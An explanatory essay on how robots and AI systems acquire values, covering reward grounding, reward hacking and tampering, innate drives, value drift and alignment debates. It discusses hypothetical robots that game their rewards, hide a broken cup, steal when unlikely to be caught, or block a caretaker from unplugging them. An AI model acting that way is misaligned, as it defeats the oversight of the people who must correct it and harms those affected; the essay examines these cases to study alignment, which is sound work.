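In *From social interaction to ethical AI*, Rolf, Crook and Steil set out a developmental roadmap towards machines that behave in socially acceptable ways. They call for rewards that come from social interaction, and for learning systems that can do more with those rewards than plain reinforcement learning can. Above all, they suggest using "needs" to link rewards and goals, both when a robot decides what to do and when it communicates with people.

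A robot can learn more from being told what people need than from praise or blame. With a penalty of 10 for visiting people at night, the robot in the earlier example would stay out of the bedroom but might vacuum just outside the door. Its user would have to add another penalty for that, and another for playing music. If the robot understood that people need to sleep, it could work out all three rules from one explanation, and also that someone who naps in the afternoon shouldn't be visited then.

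Likewise, a robot that knows people need to get out of a burning building has a reason to clear the fire door that nobody checks, and perhaps to report a broken exit sign that no one has mentioned to it. Of the proposals here, this one would come closest to having the robot acquire the value that prompts people's praise.

Rolf and colleagues propose questions and experiments, not a finished system. A robot could know about people's needs without acting on them, or use that knowledge only to predict more accurately what will earn praise. For the needs to guide its behaviour when nobody is watching, meeting them has to be rewarding in itself.

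## Why is it hard to make a robot's values refer to the right things?

For a robot to find meeting people's needs rewarding in itself, it must have an internal signal that rises when someone gets what they need. Grounding is the connection between that signal and what the designer wants it to represent in the world. Poor grounding also affects whatever the robot builds on the signal. Rolf and Asada argue that a goal only describes a desire that a reward or value system already supplies, and doesn't create one, so a robot that extracts goals from a badly grounded reward will get badly grounded goals.

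Grounding can fail because a sensor responds to the wrong thing, or because the robot finds a way to raise the signal without doing what the designer wanted. The designer may also need to refer to a concept that the robot hasn't learned yet. Finally, a value that starts out correct can change with experience.

### What a taste sensor measures

Darwin VII learned to approach striped blocks and avoid blob-covered ones by "tasting" them, which, according to Edelman, meant measuring their electrical conductance. Judging from this design, not from an experiment with such blocks, a blob-covered block would have tasted good if it conducted well, and varnish would have made a striped block taste bad. Stripes and high conductance always went together in the robot's enclosure, so the difference between them didn't matter.

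Darwin VII's taste couldn't be wrong, because its designers had defined conductance itself as good, not as a sign of something else. Errors become possible when the signal is meant to indicate something other than what the sensor measures. Suppose an engineer wants the corridor robot to collect batteries, and gives it a conductance sensor because batteries have metal casings. In a test room with 10 batteries and 90 plastic cubes, every good taste comes from a battery. In an office with 10 batteries and 90 spoons, keys and staplers, only one good taste in 10 does. The sensor measures conductance equally well in both rooms, so grounding depends on the robot's surroundings as well as its hardware.

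Animals have imperfect detectors too. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, gives the example of an innate circuit for detecting venomous spiders. It responds to simple patterns of shape and movement, so centipedes and harmless spiders also set it off, and it may miss an odd-looking venomous spider that sits still.

According to Krichmar and Hwu, robots' value systems are cut off from their bodies, and this problem is unsolved. They suggest tying a robot's hunger to its battery level. A battery gauge is a closer measure of the robot's actual needs than a conductance sensor, though it can still give a false reading. They also describe a six-legged robot, built by Cully and colleagues, that detects damage to its legs and chooses a gait predicted to work better. They present it as a step towards robots that detect drops in their own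 performance. Such a robot could respond to a broken leg, a loose screw or a slippery floor without a separate sensor for each.

A common remedy is to combine several independent signals. The corridor robot could accept an object as a battery only if the object conducts, weighs about as much as a battery and raises the robot's charge when plugged in. If 10% of non-batteries pass each test and the tests are independent, one in 1,000 passes all three. Using three conductance sensors instead would not help, because a metal spoon would pass all three tests.

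Krichmar and Hwu make the same distinction between redundancy (identical copies) and degeneracy (different parts that can do the same job). Their evidence for degeneracy comes from Darwin X, a robot with vision, whiskers, a compass and a laser range finder. Its behaviour stayed stable even when the researchers disabled one or more of these senses. This is good evidence that varied senses help a robot keep track of where it is. It is only indirect evidence about values, because the researchers didn't test whether the robot could tell good things from bad ones.

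### Reward hacking and reward tampering

Even with a good sensor, a robot can learn to get reward in a way its designer didn't want. This is called reward hacking if the reward mechanism still works as designed, and reward tampering if the robot changes the mechanism itself. For example, if the corridor robot receives a reward for each contact with its dock, bumping the dock over and over is reward hacking, while wedging a coin into the contact sensor so that it reads "docked" all day is reward tampering.

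Reward hacking can occur when a designer confuses value with reward. In the earlier Q-learning example, turning towards the dock acquired a value of about 0.84 because it led to charging. Suppose an engineer tries to speed up learning by giving the robot a reward of 0.84 for that turn. Turning and then docking is now worth 0.84 + 0.9 × 1.45, or about 2.1. But the robot can instead keep turning towards the dock and away again, collecting 0.84 on every second step. Doing this indefinitely is worth 0.84 ÷ (1 − 0.9²), or about 4.4, so the robot will keep turning at the corner until its battery runs out.

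In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes argues that there is no principled distinction between a clever solution the designer hadn't thought of and a loophole in the reward function. An engineer can often tell them apart afterwards, but both earn the same reward. A learning method that is better at finding surprising solutions will therefore tend to find more loopholes.

In *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, Adorno, Moharir and Kandala simulated loneliness that drifts over time, with repeated short-term comfort adding to a running total of harm. Agents trained to maximise engagement gave immediate relief but did not improve the underlying loneliness. The harm from repeated comfort is an assumption of the simulation, not evidence about lonely people. If comfort does have that effect, a companion robot rewarded for minutes of conversation could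 serve its user badly.

The button in Metoyer's 2026 simulation is closer to tampering, because it set the agent's needs to 0 without satisfying them. One early press was enough to spoil later learning, so tampering can ruin an agent's values even if the agent doesn't seek it out. Yang's *Doom* agents also changed their own reward, by shifting its weight towards kills, but their design allowed this.

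Reward models that score videos of a robot can also have loopholes. *D&A* reported in 2026 that existing scoring systems often credit failed attempts with progress. Suppose a model gives 5 points for a successful grasp and 1 for a failed one. A robot that succeeds half the time averages 3. If it can always earn 4 by closing its gripper behind the cup, where the camera can't see the gap, it will learn to do that instead of grasping the cup.

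A low average error doesn't rule this out. The benchmarks in the previous section mostly measure errors on recorded videos, but a learning robot shifts towards whatever behaviour the model scores too highly. These benchmarks show that exploitable errors exist but don't measure how often robots exploit them.

Tampering is possible because reward is separate from the thing it stands for. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes stresses that reward is a signal in the brain, not physical stuff in the environment. A Q-learning robot would have to discover the coin trick by chance before it could learn to value it, but a robot that plans with a model of its own sensors might work out the trick before trying it.

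An engineer can make tampering harder by keeping the program that calculates the reward on hardware the robot can't alter. This doesn't protect the contact sensor, which has to be out in the corridor. A second signal would help, since a battery that keeps draining while the sensor reads "docked" is a sign that something is wrong.

Byrnes has called for a research field devoted to designing reward functions. He focuses on rewards that wouldn't produce ruthless, power-seeking agents, and takes human social instincts as evidence that such rewards exist. In *Reward Function Design*, from December 2025, he says he has made some progress but doesn't have all the answers.

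### Turner's argument about the genome

Some values concern things that no simple sensor can detect. An engineer might want a robot to care whether people are safe, but has to write the value system before the robot has learned the concept of safety.

Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at UC Berkeley, argued in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that the genome faces a similar obstacle. He gives the example of an AI that should value trees. Even if the AI will learn a roughly human concept of a tree, nobody knows before training which parts of its network will encode that concept, so nobody can write a program in advance that reliably reads the AI's estimate of the number of trees from its network.

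In one copy of the corridor robot, unit 52 of the network might come to respond to people. In another copy, with different random starting connections, unit 52 might respond to door handles. A line of code that gives a reward whenever unit 52 is active would make the first robot value people and the second value door handles.

Turner thinks the human cortex probably also starts with random connections. If so, genes can't specify a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about death, their family or another person's status, but they can specify circuits connected to the senses, because those connections are in predictable places. For example, a circuit connected to cells in the eye could respond to cute faces by triggering reward. Turner concludes that genes supply fairly simple machinery, such as reward circuits and learning rules, and that more abstract values develop from it.

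Turner thinks there is probably no genetic circuit that finds the concept "person" by its position in the brain. Such a circuit would depend on concepts forming in predictable places relative to one another. But people who are blind from birth develop very different functional areas in their brains, so the circuit would miss the concept. If it were an important reason why people care about others, people born blind would lack that effect.

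Some of the most detailed objections came from readers' comments on the essay. One reader argues that evolution had produced systems for finding food and avoiding danger long before the cortex existed. On this view, the cortex learns partly by predicting the body's internal signals, which ties its concepts to the older systems. For example, just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon activates the body's fear response. Turner agrees that the older systems exist, but asks for evidence that they give genes access to abstract concepts.

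Another reader proposes "proxy matching", in which an innate circuit only has to pick out roughly the right thing during an early period of learning. For example, a young chick follows large, nearby moving things, which are normally its parents. Its brain then learns to recognise those particular animals, and the learned response takes over. This sometimes fails, and the chick imprints on a person or a glider instead. Turner replies that imprinting relies on things the senses can detect directly, and asks what the proxy could be for a concept such as "someone's cheating me".

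Turner's question is hard, but proxy matching weakens the claim in his title. If a crude detector can train an accurate one, genes can influence which concept matters without specifying where it is in the brain. The dispute is partly about whether to call this "direct" access.

*The heritability of human values* criticises shard theory, a broader account of values that Turner developed with Quintin Pope, from the perspective of behaviour genetics. Evidence that values are heritable wouldn't by itself refute Turner, because genes that strengthen an innate reward would also affect what a person learns to value. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* estimates that describing people's innate reward circuitry would take perhaps thousands of lines of pseudocode, but describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. The commenter points out that humans have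 roughly 25,000 genes and 100 trillion synapses.

Turner has also become less certain. He originally put the chance that evolution had found a way to detect thoughts about other people at under 4%. After a conversation, he raised his estimate for access to several such mental events to about 8%, then lowered it to 3% in August 2022. In October 2024 he raised it to 30%, citing gradient routing, a training method that confines what a network learns from particular data to chosen parts of the network. He still thinks his conclusion is more likely than not, but he is now much less confident than the word "inaccessible" in his essay's title suggests.

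Robot designers have options that evolution didn't. They can install a vision-language model that already has concepts for trees, cups and people, and refer to these by name from the start. But the robot inherits the model's mistakes, and the designer still can't yet refer to concepts that the robot will form later. Designers can also look inside the trained network for the concept they want. Byrnes supports such research but warns against relying on it for an AI that keeps learning, because the AI might have millions of concepts to examine, and they would keep changing.

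### Byrnes's trained predictors

Byrnes agrees that the cortex learns its concepts from scratch and proposes a way to attach values to them without knowing where they are. He divides the brain into two parts. The "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, starts with random connections. The "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives and reactions.

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he describes a "short-term predictor" that links the two. It receives the activity of the cortex as input and learns to predict a reaction in the Steering Subsystem. Fear of spiders might develop like this:

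1. A spider runs across the floor, and a crude detector in the brainstem triggers a jittery reaction.
2. The brainstem also draws the person's eyes and attention to the spider, which interrupts any daydream.
3. The predictor compares its output with the actual reaction, and adjusts its connections from whatever the cortex is now representing.
4. Later, when someone says there is a spider behind the person, the thought of it activates the predictor, which triggers the reaction.

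An engineer could build a simple version into the corridor robot. Suppose a downward-facing sensor makes the robot stop at any drop, and a predictor learns when this will happen:

new weight = old weight + learning rate × (actual reaction − predicted reaction) × unit's activity

Unit 52 in this robot happens to respond to the sight of stairs. Its weight starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and a complete stop counts as a reaction of 1. If no other unit contributes, the weight rises to 0.5 after one encounter, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. The robot then starts to react when it sees stairs from across the corridor. The drop sensor trained the connection, so the engineer never had to find out that unit 52 stood for stairs.

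The shift of attention in step 2 matters because the predictor learns from whatever the cortex is representing at that moment. Without that shift, a person who was daydreaming about a singer when the spider appeared might learn to feel jittery about the singer. The robot that linked its parent's frown to a rug made a similar mistake.

Darwin VII provides some evidence that a simple version works. Taste triggered its value system from the start, and learning let the sight of a block trigger it too. But the stripes and blobs on the blocks are easy concepts. Byrnes has the harder task of explaining reactions to another person's feelings, which no simple sensor detects.

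In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes suggests that the brain's representations of "his stomach is getting punched" and "my stomach is getting punched" partly overlap. A predictor trained on a person's own pain would then also respond weakly to someone else's. The Steering Subsystem could use this signal to trigger a social reaction, kind or cruel. In the more detailed version of the theory, noticing another person briefly reduces attention to one's own bodily sensations, so the signal is more likely to reflect the other person's feelings.

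Byrnes considers the innate detectors and the predictors "rock-solid", feels "pretty good" about the roles of attention and empathy, and regards his examples of particular social instincts as much more speculative. One of his reasons for including the brief empathetic signals is that he can't think of another way to build most social instincts. This is weak evidence, because someone else may think of one.

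The theory also depends on the cortex learning from scratch. In his revised series, Byrnes names Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby among those who would probably disagree, because they think much of the mind's machinery is innate. He expects support from computational neuroscientists such as Randall O'Reilly. If the cortex has some innate concepts, evolution could have attached values to them more directly, which would weaken Turner's argument and the need for Byrnes's mechanism.

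Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* gives a sympathetic account of the same division of the brain. It adds that the Steering Subsystem directs people's attention to faces and voices, which would help them learn language and social skills. The latest version of Byrnes's theory, the May 2026 preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, keeps the main components and still calls the result a "sketch".

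### How acquired values drift

Acquired values depend on predictions, so they change when the predictions do. Suppose the corridor robot always passes a poster, turns a corner, sees the green lamp and then charges, and only charging has innate value, with a reward of 1. The robot estimates the value of each situation with a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount of 0.9. After it has learned the route, the dock loses power:

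| Stage | Poster | Corner | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 successful trip | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After 2 successful trips | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| After 3 successful trips | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| After many successful trips | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| After 1 failed trip | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| After 2 failed trips | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| After 3 failed trips | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.13 |

Value spreads backwards from charging to the lamp, then the corner, and finally the poster. When charging fails, they lose value in the same order. After three failed trips, the lamp has lost most of its value but the poster has lost very little, so the robot may keep setting off towards a dock that no longer works.

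This kind of change is mostly useful, since a robot should stop valuing a lamp that no longer leads to power. It works because the reward for charging is fixed and keeps correcting the learned estimates. Darwin VII's fixed response to taste similarly let it relearn after the researchers swapped the tastes of the blocks. These results support protecting innate values from learning, provided the designer chose them well, because protection also preserves any mistakes in them.

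The concepts that a robot's values depend on can also change as it learns. A commenter on *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, Byrnes's online series, points out that predictors have to adjust as these concepts change, or they will slowly become less accurate. For example, unit 52 might respond to stairs at first, but after months of learning respond to any dark rectangle. The robot would then hesitate at open doors and might no longer react to brightly lit stairs, even though the weight of its connection from unit 52 was still 0.875.

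Values can survive major changes in concepts. Turner notes that people still love dogs after learning that dogs are made of cells, and doubts that genes contain a special procedure for preserving such values. One reply to his essay suggests that a learner keeps many overlapping descriptions of the world, so a new description rarely replaces the one that a value depends on. If that is right, a robot that adds concepts without overwriting old ones should have more stable values.

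Designers could also protect an acquired value by freezing it. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes uses this idea to explain imprinting in geese. Between 13 and 16 hours after a gosling hatches, a crude detector trains a predictor to recognise the gosling's mother. The predictor then stops learning permanently, so the gosling's attachment can't drift. But this also means that a gosling that has imprinted on a boot can't correct its mistake. Byrnes considers this account plausible but says he hasn't read the imprinting research deeply enough to know whether it is correct.

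In his account of young children's fear of strangers, the predictor can keep learning. An unfamiliar adult triggers fear at first, and the predictor learns to predict that fear. If the adult stays, plays and does nothing bad, the fear subsides and the predictor learns to predict a pleasant time. A robot that learned this way could get used to a new colleague, but someone who was pleasant for long enough could also train it to ignore a real danger.

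The concepts that feed into a frozen predictor can still change. If the corridor robot's designer fixes the weight from unit 52, and that unit later starts responding to doors, the robot will be permanently wary of doors. This is less of a problem for Byrnes's imprinting predictor because it relies mainly on visual input. A designer could similarly connect a protected value to sensors, or to a part of the network that no longer learns, but the robot then couldn't refine that value as its understanding improved.

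The alternative is to keep correcting what a value refers to. A commenter on *Neuroscience of human social instincts* speculates that regular contact with other people keeps a person's response to other people's pain attached to the right concept, and that this connection could shift in someone who saw no human faces for months, even in pictures.

People can correct a robot in the same way. SAIL's trainer, for example, punished the robot for looking at a toy. This works only for mistakes that people notice, and a robot may learn to avoid the correction instead of the mistake. For the corridor robot, a sensible compromise would be to make its response to the drop sensor permanent, let it relearn lamps and routes, and have someone regularly test whether it still recognises stairs. The faster its concepts change, the more often someone would have to run that test.

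## Could such a value system carry human values?

The mechanism that makes a robot curious or leads it to keep its battery charged could also reward it for helping people. An engineer could give the corridor robot, which already needs energy and a cool motor, a third need that grows whenever someone nearby is in distress. If the robot could detect distress reliably, it would learn to relieve that distress just as it learned to reach its dock, without needing any other reward.

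That would cover one thing people value, but people also keep promises, argue about fairness and sometimes decide that they were wrong to want something. Researchers disagree about whether values like these could grow out of a few built-in drives, and about whether a robot with drives of its own would stay under human control.

### Starting from the emotions of mammals

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, trace human values to three sources: values that all mammals share, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural change. For the shared part they use a list by Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven, who link seven emotional systems to circuits lying mostly beneath the cortex:

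| System | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| Seeking | Exploring, or looking for food and shelter |
| Rage | Attacking a particular threat |
| Fear | Freezing, then trying to escape |
| Lust | Courtship and reproduction |
| Care | Looking after offspring and other loved ones |
| Panic/grief | Distress at separation, which drives an animal towards company |
| Play | Bonding and practising skills |

Some of these resemble existing robot designs. Seeking is close to curiosity, CarlRoomba had a simple version of fear, and Kismet's drive for social contact serves some of the same functions as panic/grief. None of the robots described so far has a close counterpart to care.

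Sarma and Hay want to give a machine a better starting point for inferring people's values from their behaviour. Their example is a household robot that works out that the family pet is nutritious but doesn't recognise that the family loves it. Suppose the robot considers it equally likely that a cat is food or a companion, and that people are four times as likely to stroke a companion. After seeing someone stroke the cat once, it puts the chance that the cat is a companion at 80%, and it needs three such observations to exceed 97%. A robot that already knows how readily mammals bond might start at 90%, and would need only one observation to exceed 97%.

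The list is more convincing as a description of people than as a source of the robot's own motives, but Sarma and Hay move between these uses. They imagine an AI with a "core mammalian goal structure" that refines its values by studying human literature and film. Knowing about rage can help a robot avoid provoking people, but having a rage system might lead it to attack them. A fear system would also violate Stuart Russell's principle, which they quote, that a machine should have no innate desire to protect itself.

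They don't claim that mammalian values are the same as human values. They suggest testing the idea, once the technology allows it, by comparing the goals a program infers from videos of people with those it infers from videos of other mammals.

### From reward to moral feeling

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes how reward could turn into something more like a human value. Sotala defines human values as concepts that summarise situations in which a person has received rewards, and that have come to feel good or bad as a result. For example, a child whose friends often comfort her might form a concept of friendship that feels good in itself. In Sotala's account, these feelings are at least part of how the brain stores its value function.

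This definition can avoid errors that come from inferring values from choices alone. Sotala describes a test in which children point at one of two trays and receive the treats from the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get two, although they understand the rule. A robot that took every choice as a preference would conclude that they wanted fewer treats, but one that also considered what the children enjoy would not.

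Sotala also says that some values keep their appeal after the original reward has gone. Ordinary Q-learning doesn't produce such values. When the corridor robot's dock lost power, the green lamp lost its value, whereas a person may value friendship through years when it brings mostly trouble. To have such lasting values, a robot would need an extra mechanism, such as freezing some of what it has learned. Sotala acknowledges that his framework is not specific enough to yield new predictions. It also wouldn't have predicted the known result that less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian judgements in moral dilemmas.

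In *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) propose that a robot should learn morality through its own body and emotions. They list seven requirements: values rooted in its body, development through interaction, social emotions, learning by observation, perceiving causes, learning the consequences of actions, and inferring other agents' goals.

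In the main example, one agent hits another while the robot watches. The victim cries out, and the robot uses the cry to lower its own estimate of the value of hitting. If a cry counts as −1, the learning rate is 0.3, and later rewards are ignored, the estimate falls from 0 to −0.3. The robot has learned something about hitting without hurting anyone. It can also learn to expect trouble from the attacker and intervene sooner next time.

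The robot's emotional state after an event depends on what it expected:

emotional value afterwards = value of the outcome − value of the expected outcome

If the robot expects a scolding worth −0.8 and none comes, subtracting the expected value from the actual value of 0 gives 0.8, which corresponds to relief. Darwin X learned from a similar subtraction. However, a robot that broke a cup and escaped a scolding by hiding the pieces would also get a positive result, and could learn to hide the pieces next time.

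The evidence that watching others leads to good behaviour is mixed. Balkenius and colleagues cite an experiment in which infants of six and ten months preferred a figure that helped a climber up a hill to one that pushed it down. They also cite one in which children who had watched an adult attack a doll became more aggressive towards it themselves. In the hitting example, the robot sides with the victim because its designer made a cry count as bad.

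Balkenius and colleagues outline a value system but do not present a working robot. They concede that a robot built this way would struggle to learn why flying a flag upside down offends people, because nobody gets visibly hurt and the flag's importance is symbolic. They also leave out language, which would let people explain such norms.

### A fixed cost and a trainable critic

In 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed building drives into much more capable machines. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a "cost module" that outputs a single number for the machine's discomfort. One part, the intrinsic cost, is fixed and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage. The other, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The two parts correspond to reward and a value function with the signs reversed, since the machine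 tries to keep its cost low. In slides from the same year, LeCun (2022) also used the critic to implement subgoals.

LeCun's 2022 paper suggests possible ingredients for the intrinsic cost, including hunger, pain, curiosity, enjoyment of praise, and pleasure at other people's joy. He wanted people to keep this cost fixed so that the machine couldn't drift towards bad behaviour.

A single number lets one drive outweigh another. Suppose the corridor robot is low on energy and someone is standing in the doorway to its dock. It predicts these costs:

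| Plan | Energy cost | Cost of the person's pain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push past | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Wait | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The robot pushes past. If its designer doubles the weight on pain, the penalty for pushing past becomes 0.7, and the robot waits until the penalty for waiting exceeds that. A guardrail that rules out every plan in which the robot hits someone would keep it waiting indefinitely, provided it predicts the collision correctly.

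LeCun has since put more emphasis on guardrails and on goals that people set. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called for machines that reason and plan yet are "steerable and safe". In August 2025, Crest Africa reported his response to Geoffrey Hinton, who had argued that AI needs something like maternal instincts. LeCun called this a simplified version of his own proposal, in which a machine can act only towards objectives that people give it, subject to guardrails. These guardrails would include submission to humans, empathy, and simpler rules such as not running people over. He compared them to instincts in animals.

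He makes a similar claim in a Paris talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, where he asks for systems that are safe "by design" instead of by fine-tuning. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he also compares the risk to that of flying, which careful engineering and regulation keep low. In these statements, he doesn't explain how engineers could measure a machine's empathy the way they measure how far a wing bends.

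LeCun is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, according to the contributor note for LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (April 2026) reported that he still argues that human-like intelligence requires an alternative to large language models.

### When drives compete with human control

Steven Byrnes argues in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that hunger, pain and curiosity would each give a capable AI a reason to resist control. An AI that wants to stay charged has a reason to secure its own power supply in case people decline to recharge it. An AI that avoids pain has a reason to limit what people can do to it. A curious AI may not want to wait for people to give it something interesting to do.

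For a less dramatic case, suppose a caretaker unplugs the corridor robot's dock every Friday. A robot that learns only by Q-learning might learn to charge on Thursdays. If it could plan with a model of the caretaker, it might park in front of the socket to keep people from reaching the plug, even without any hostility towards the caretaker. Byrnes's argument therefore matters little for most of the robots described so far, but much more for the planning machines LeCun wants to build.

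Byrnes thinks removing those three drives wouldn't be enough. Curiosity may be essential for learning, and almost any other aim, such as designing a better solar cell, also gives an AI reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

Byrnes argues that hunger, pain and curiosity don't by themselves explain why many people are excellent colleagues. Most people also have innate motives for kindness and for following norms, he says, and nobody knows how to write these as code. To show the difficulty, he imagines engineers training a network on people's ratings of video frames for joy, praise, company and pain, then freezing it. An AI could earn top scores from this network by strapping people to beds and giving them opioids until they thanked it.

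Byrnes admits that he is guessing at details LeCun left out. His example doesn't rule out a better design, but it shows that specifying empathy takes much more than listing it as an ingredient.

Complete obedience also has problems. McKinlay and colleagues' review of research on aligning AI with human values describes a study by Smitha Milli and colleagues of people who give imperfect orders. Agents that tried to serve people's underlying preferences performed better than those that simply obeyed. A robot benefits from the freedom to disobey only if it identifies those preferences correctly.

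### Goals that nobody foresaw

A robot with a value system may also form goals that neither its designer nor its owner had in mind. Rolf and Crook explain in *What if* that a value function can estimate the value of situations the robot has never experienced, and that the robot can adopt the most promising one as a goal.

Suppose a household robot has learned a value of 0.6 for its owner eating something sweet and 0.3 for its owner getting a surprise. If its value function adds these, an unexpected cake is worth 0.9, so the robot may decide to bake one without being asked. If the robot has also noticed how much the neighbours' barking dog annoys its owner, the same process may lead it to injure or kill the dog to silence it.

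Instructions can cause trouble too. Rolf and Crook imagine an owner sending a household robot to withdraw money from a cash machine. At home, the robot can take any object its owner wants, so it may never have learned about property. If it can't withdraw the money, it might steal some instead.

They don't argue that anyone should build such robots, but they doubt that fixed rules would keep the robots ethical. Designers can't write rules for goals they don't foresee. Simple rules also fail when every option does harm, and a set of rules gets harder to keep consistent as it grows.

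One proposal is that a robot should value expected social acceptance, alongside empathy, obedience and its own needs. Before adopting a goal, even one it was ordered to pursue, the robot would predict how people will react. An order to steal would gain value from obedience but lose value because people disapprove of theft. The robot would also adjust to the people around it, so its designers' ethics wouldn't decide everything.

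### Whose acceptance, and what if nobody is watching?

Expected acceptance depends on whose reactions count. If the robot's owner reacts to silencing the dog with 1 and the neighbour with −1, equal weights give a total of 0. But a robot that spends most of its time with its owner might weight the owner's reaction at 0.9 and the neighbour's at 0.1, making the total 0.8. People the robot never meets would have no weight. Rolf and Crook mention acceptance by the owner "or also other people", but don't say how to weigh their reactions.

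It is harder for such a value system to govern what a robot does unseen. Suppose stealing the cash adds 0.5 to the robot's total because its owner will be pleased, while getting caught would subtract 5. If the chance of getting caught is 20%, the theft has an expected value of 0.5 − (0.2 × 5) = −0.5, so the robot won't steal. If the chance is 5%, the expected value is 0.5 − (0.05 × 5) = 0.25, so the robot will steal the cash.

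A designer could instead have the robot predict what people would think if they knew everything it had done. The theft would then be worth −4.5, whatever the chance of getting caught. But people don't react to things they don't know about, so the robot would have to infer their judgement from similar cases or from the reasons they give. Empathy could also help, but only if the robot notices or imagines the person it is harming.

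A robot can also be too eager for acceptance. Rolf and Crook concede that their robots would share people's ethical flaws, and cite Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which many people gave what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. They suggest that people may have to accept such flaws in robots with human-level autonomy. That is hard to accept in a product, because a manufacturer can copy one robot's flaws into thousands of others.

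### Preferences, norms and disagreement

Even a robot that reproduced human feelings perfectly might not behave well. Rage is as innate in mammals as care, so a motive isn't good just because it's innate. Balkenius and colleagues accept that their robot would learn to do what the people around it think is right, which may differ from what is right.

People can also revise a value by asking what it is for. Sotala gives the example of American law, which once held that a landowner also owned everything above the land. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. A robot that had only learned a good feeling about ownership could not tell whether a passing aeroplane was trespassing without also knowing why people care about owning land.

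Sarma and Hay see no conflict between their approach and moral philosophy, and they expect researchers to combine the two. This is sensible, but it means the mammalian systems alone aren't enough to settle moral questions.

They also suggest that many disagreements are shallower than they look. If one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian, the first may really want spice and the second noodles, so a Thai restaurant would please both. But a shared emotional system can also cause conflict. Two parents with the same instinct to care may each want the last hospital bed for their own child, and no third option will satisfy both.

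When people's interests conflict, someone has to choose a rule for combining them. Suppose three people rate one plan at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The first has the higher total, but the second is better for whoever does worst. A robot's curiosity or hunger gives no basis for choosing between these rules. McKinlay and colleagues also call this choice value-laden, and found that most of the papers they reviewed considered alignment between only two agents, where the problem is easier to overlook.

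Sotala suggests that an AI could help people resolve conflicts among their own values and, if their existing values allow it, might nudge them towards values that are easier to satisfy. That condition is a safeguard, but it fails if the AI misreads people's existing values.

### What "value" means in the two fields

Developmental roboticists and researchers on value alignment often use the same word for different things:

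| | Developmental robotics | Value alignment |
|---|---|---|
| What a value is | A signal or preference that makes an event matter | An abstract motive that guides judgements |
| Who has it | The robot | Mostly people, such as users and developers |
| Examples | Novelty, battery charge | Privacy, security |
| What counts as success | The robot learns useful behaviour | The robot's behaviour fits people's values |

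McKinlay and colleagues excluded papers that used "values" in a sense unrelated to society or ethics, which would probably have ruled out most work on curious robots. Most of the papers they kept took their idea of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory holds that some values, such as security and self-direction, are inherently opposed. By contrast, a robot's needs for energy and novelty conflict only when it can't satisfy both at once.

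The fields agree more about how values work. McKinlay and colleagues found that papers on alignment used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably, and proposed separating them. In their scheme, values are general, goals apply them to a particular situation, and preferences rank the options. The value of safety might lead to the goal of keeping a fire door clear, and that goal to a preference for moving a box before vacuuming. Merrick's robots also derived goals from values, though their values were novelty and interest.

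The review also distinguishes values that designers embed in a machine from values that people hold and the machine has to interpret. Embedded values are close to what roboticists call innate values. McKinlay and colleagues consider clear, well-defined embedded values safer, because a machine whose only value was satisfying people would be flexible but unpredictable. Roboticists' work on innate values is therefore directly useful for alignment, provided they can embed values more relevant to people than curiosity.

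Direct exchanges between the fields still seem to have been rare in 2025 and 2026. The review's search stopped in November 2023, so it doesn't cover later work. Hinton and LeCun publicly discussed instincts for AI, but neither works mainly on developmental robots. Byrnes has brought ideas about innate drives from neuroscience into AI safety. Among roboticists, Baldassarre and colleagues have come closest with their work on aligning a robot with its user's purpose, but the 2025 test used only coloured cubes, so the robot never had to choose between one person's interests and another's.
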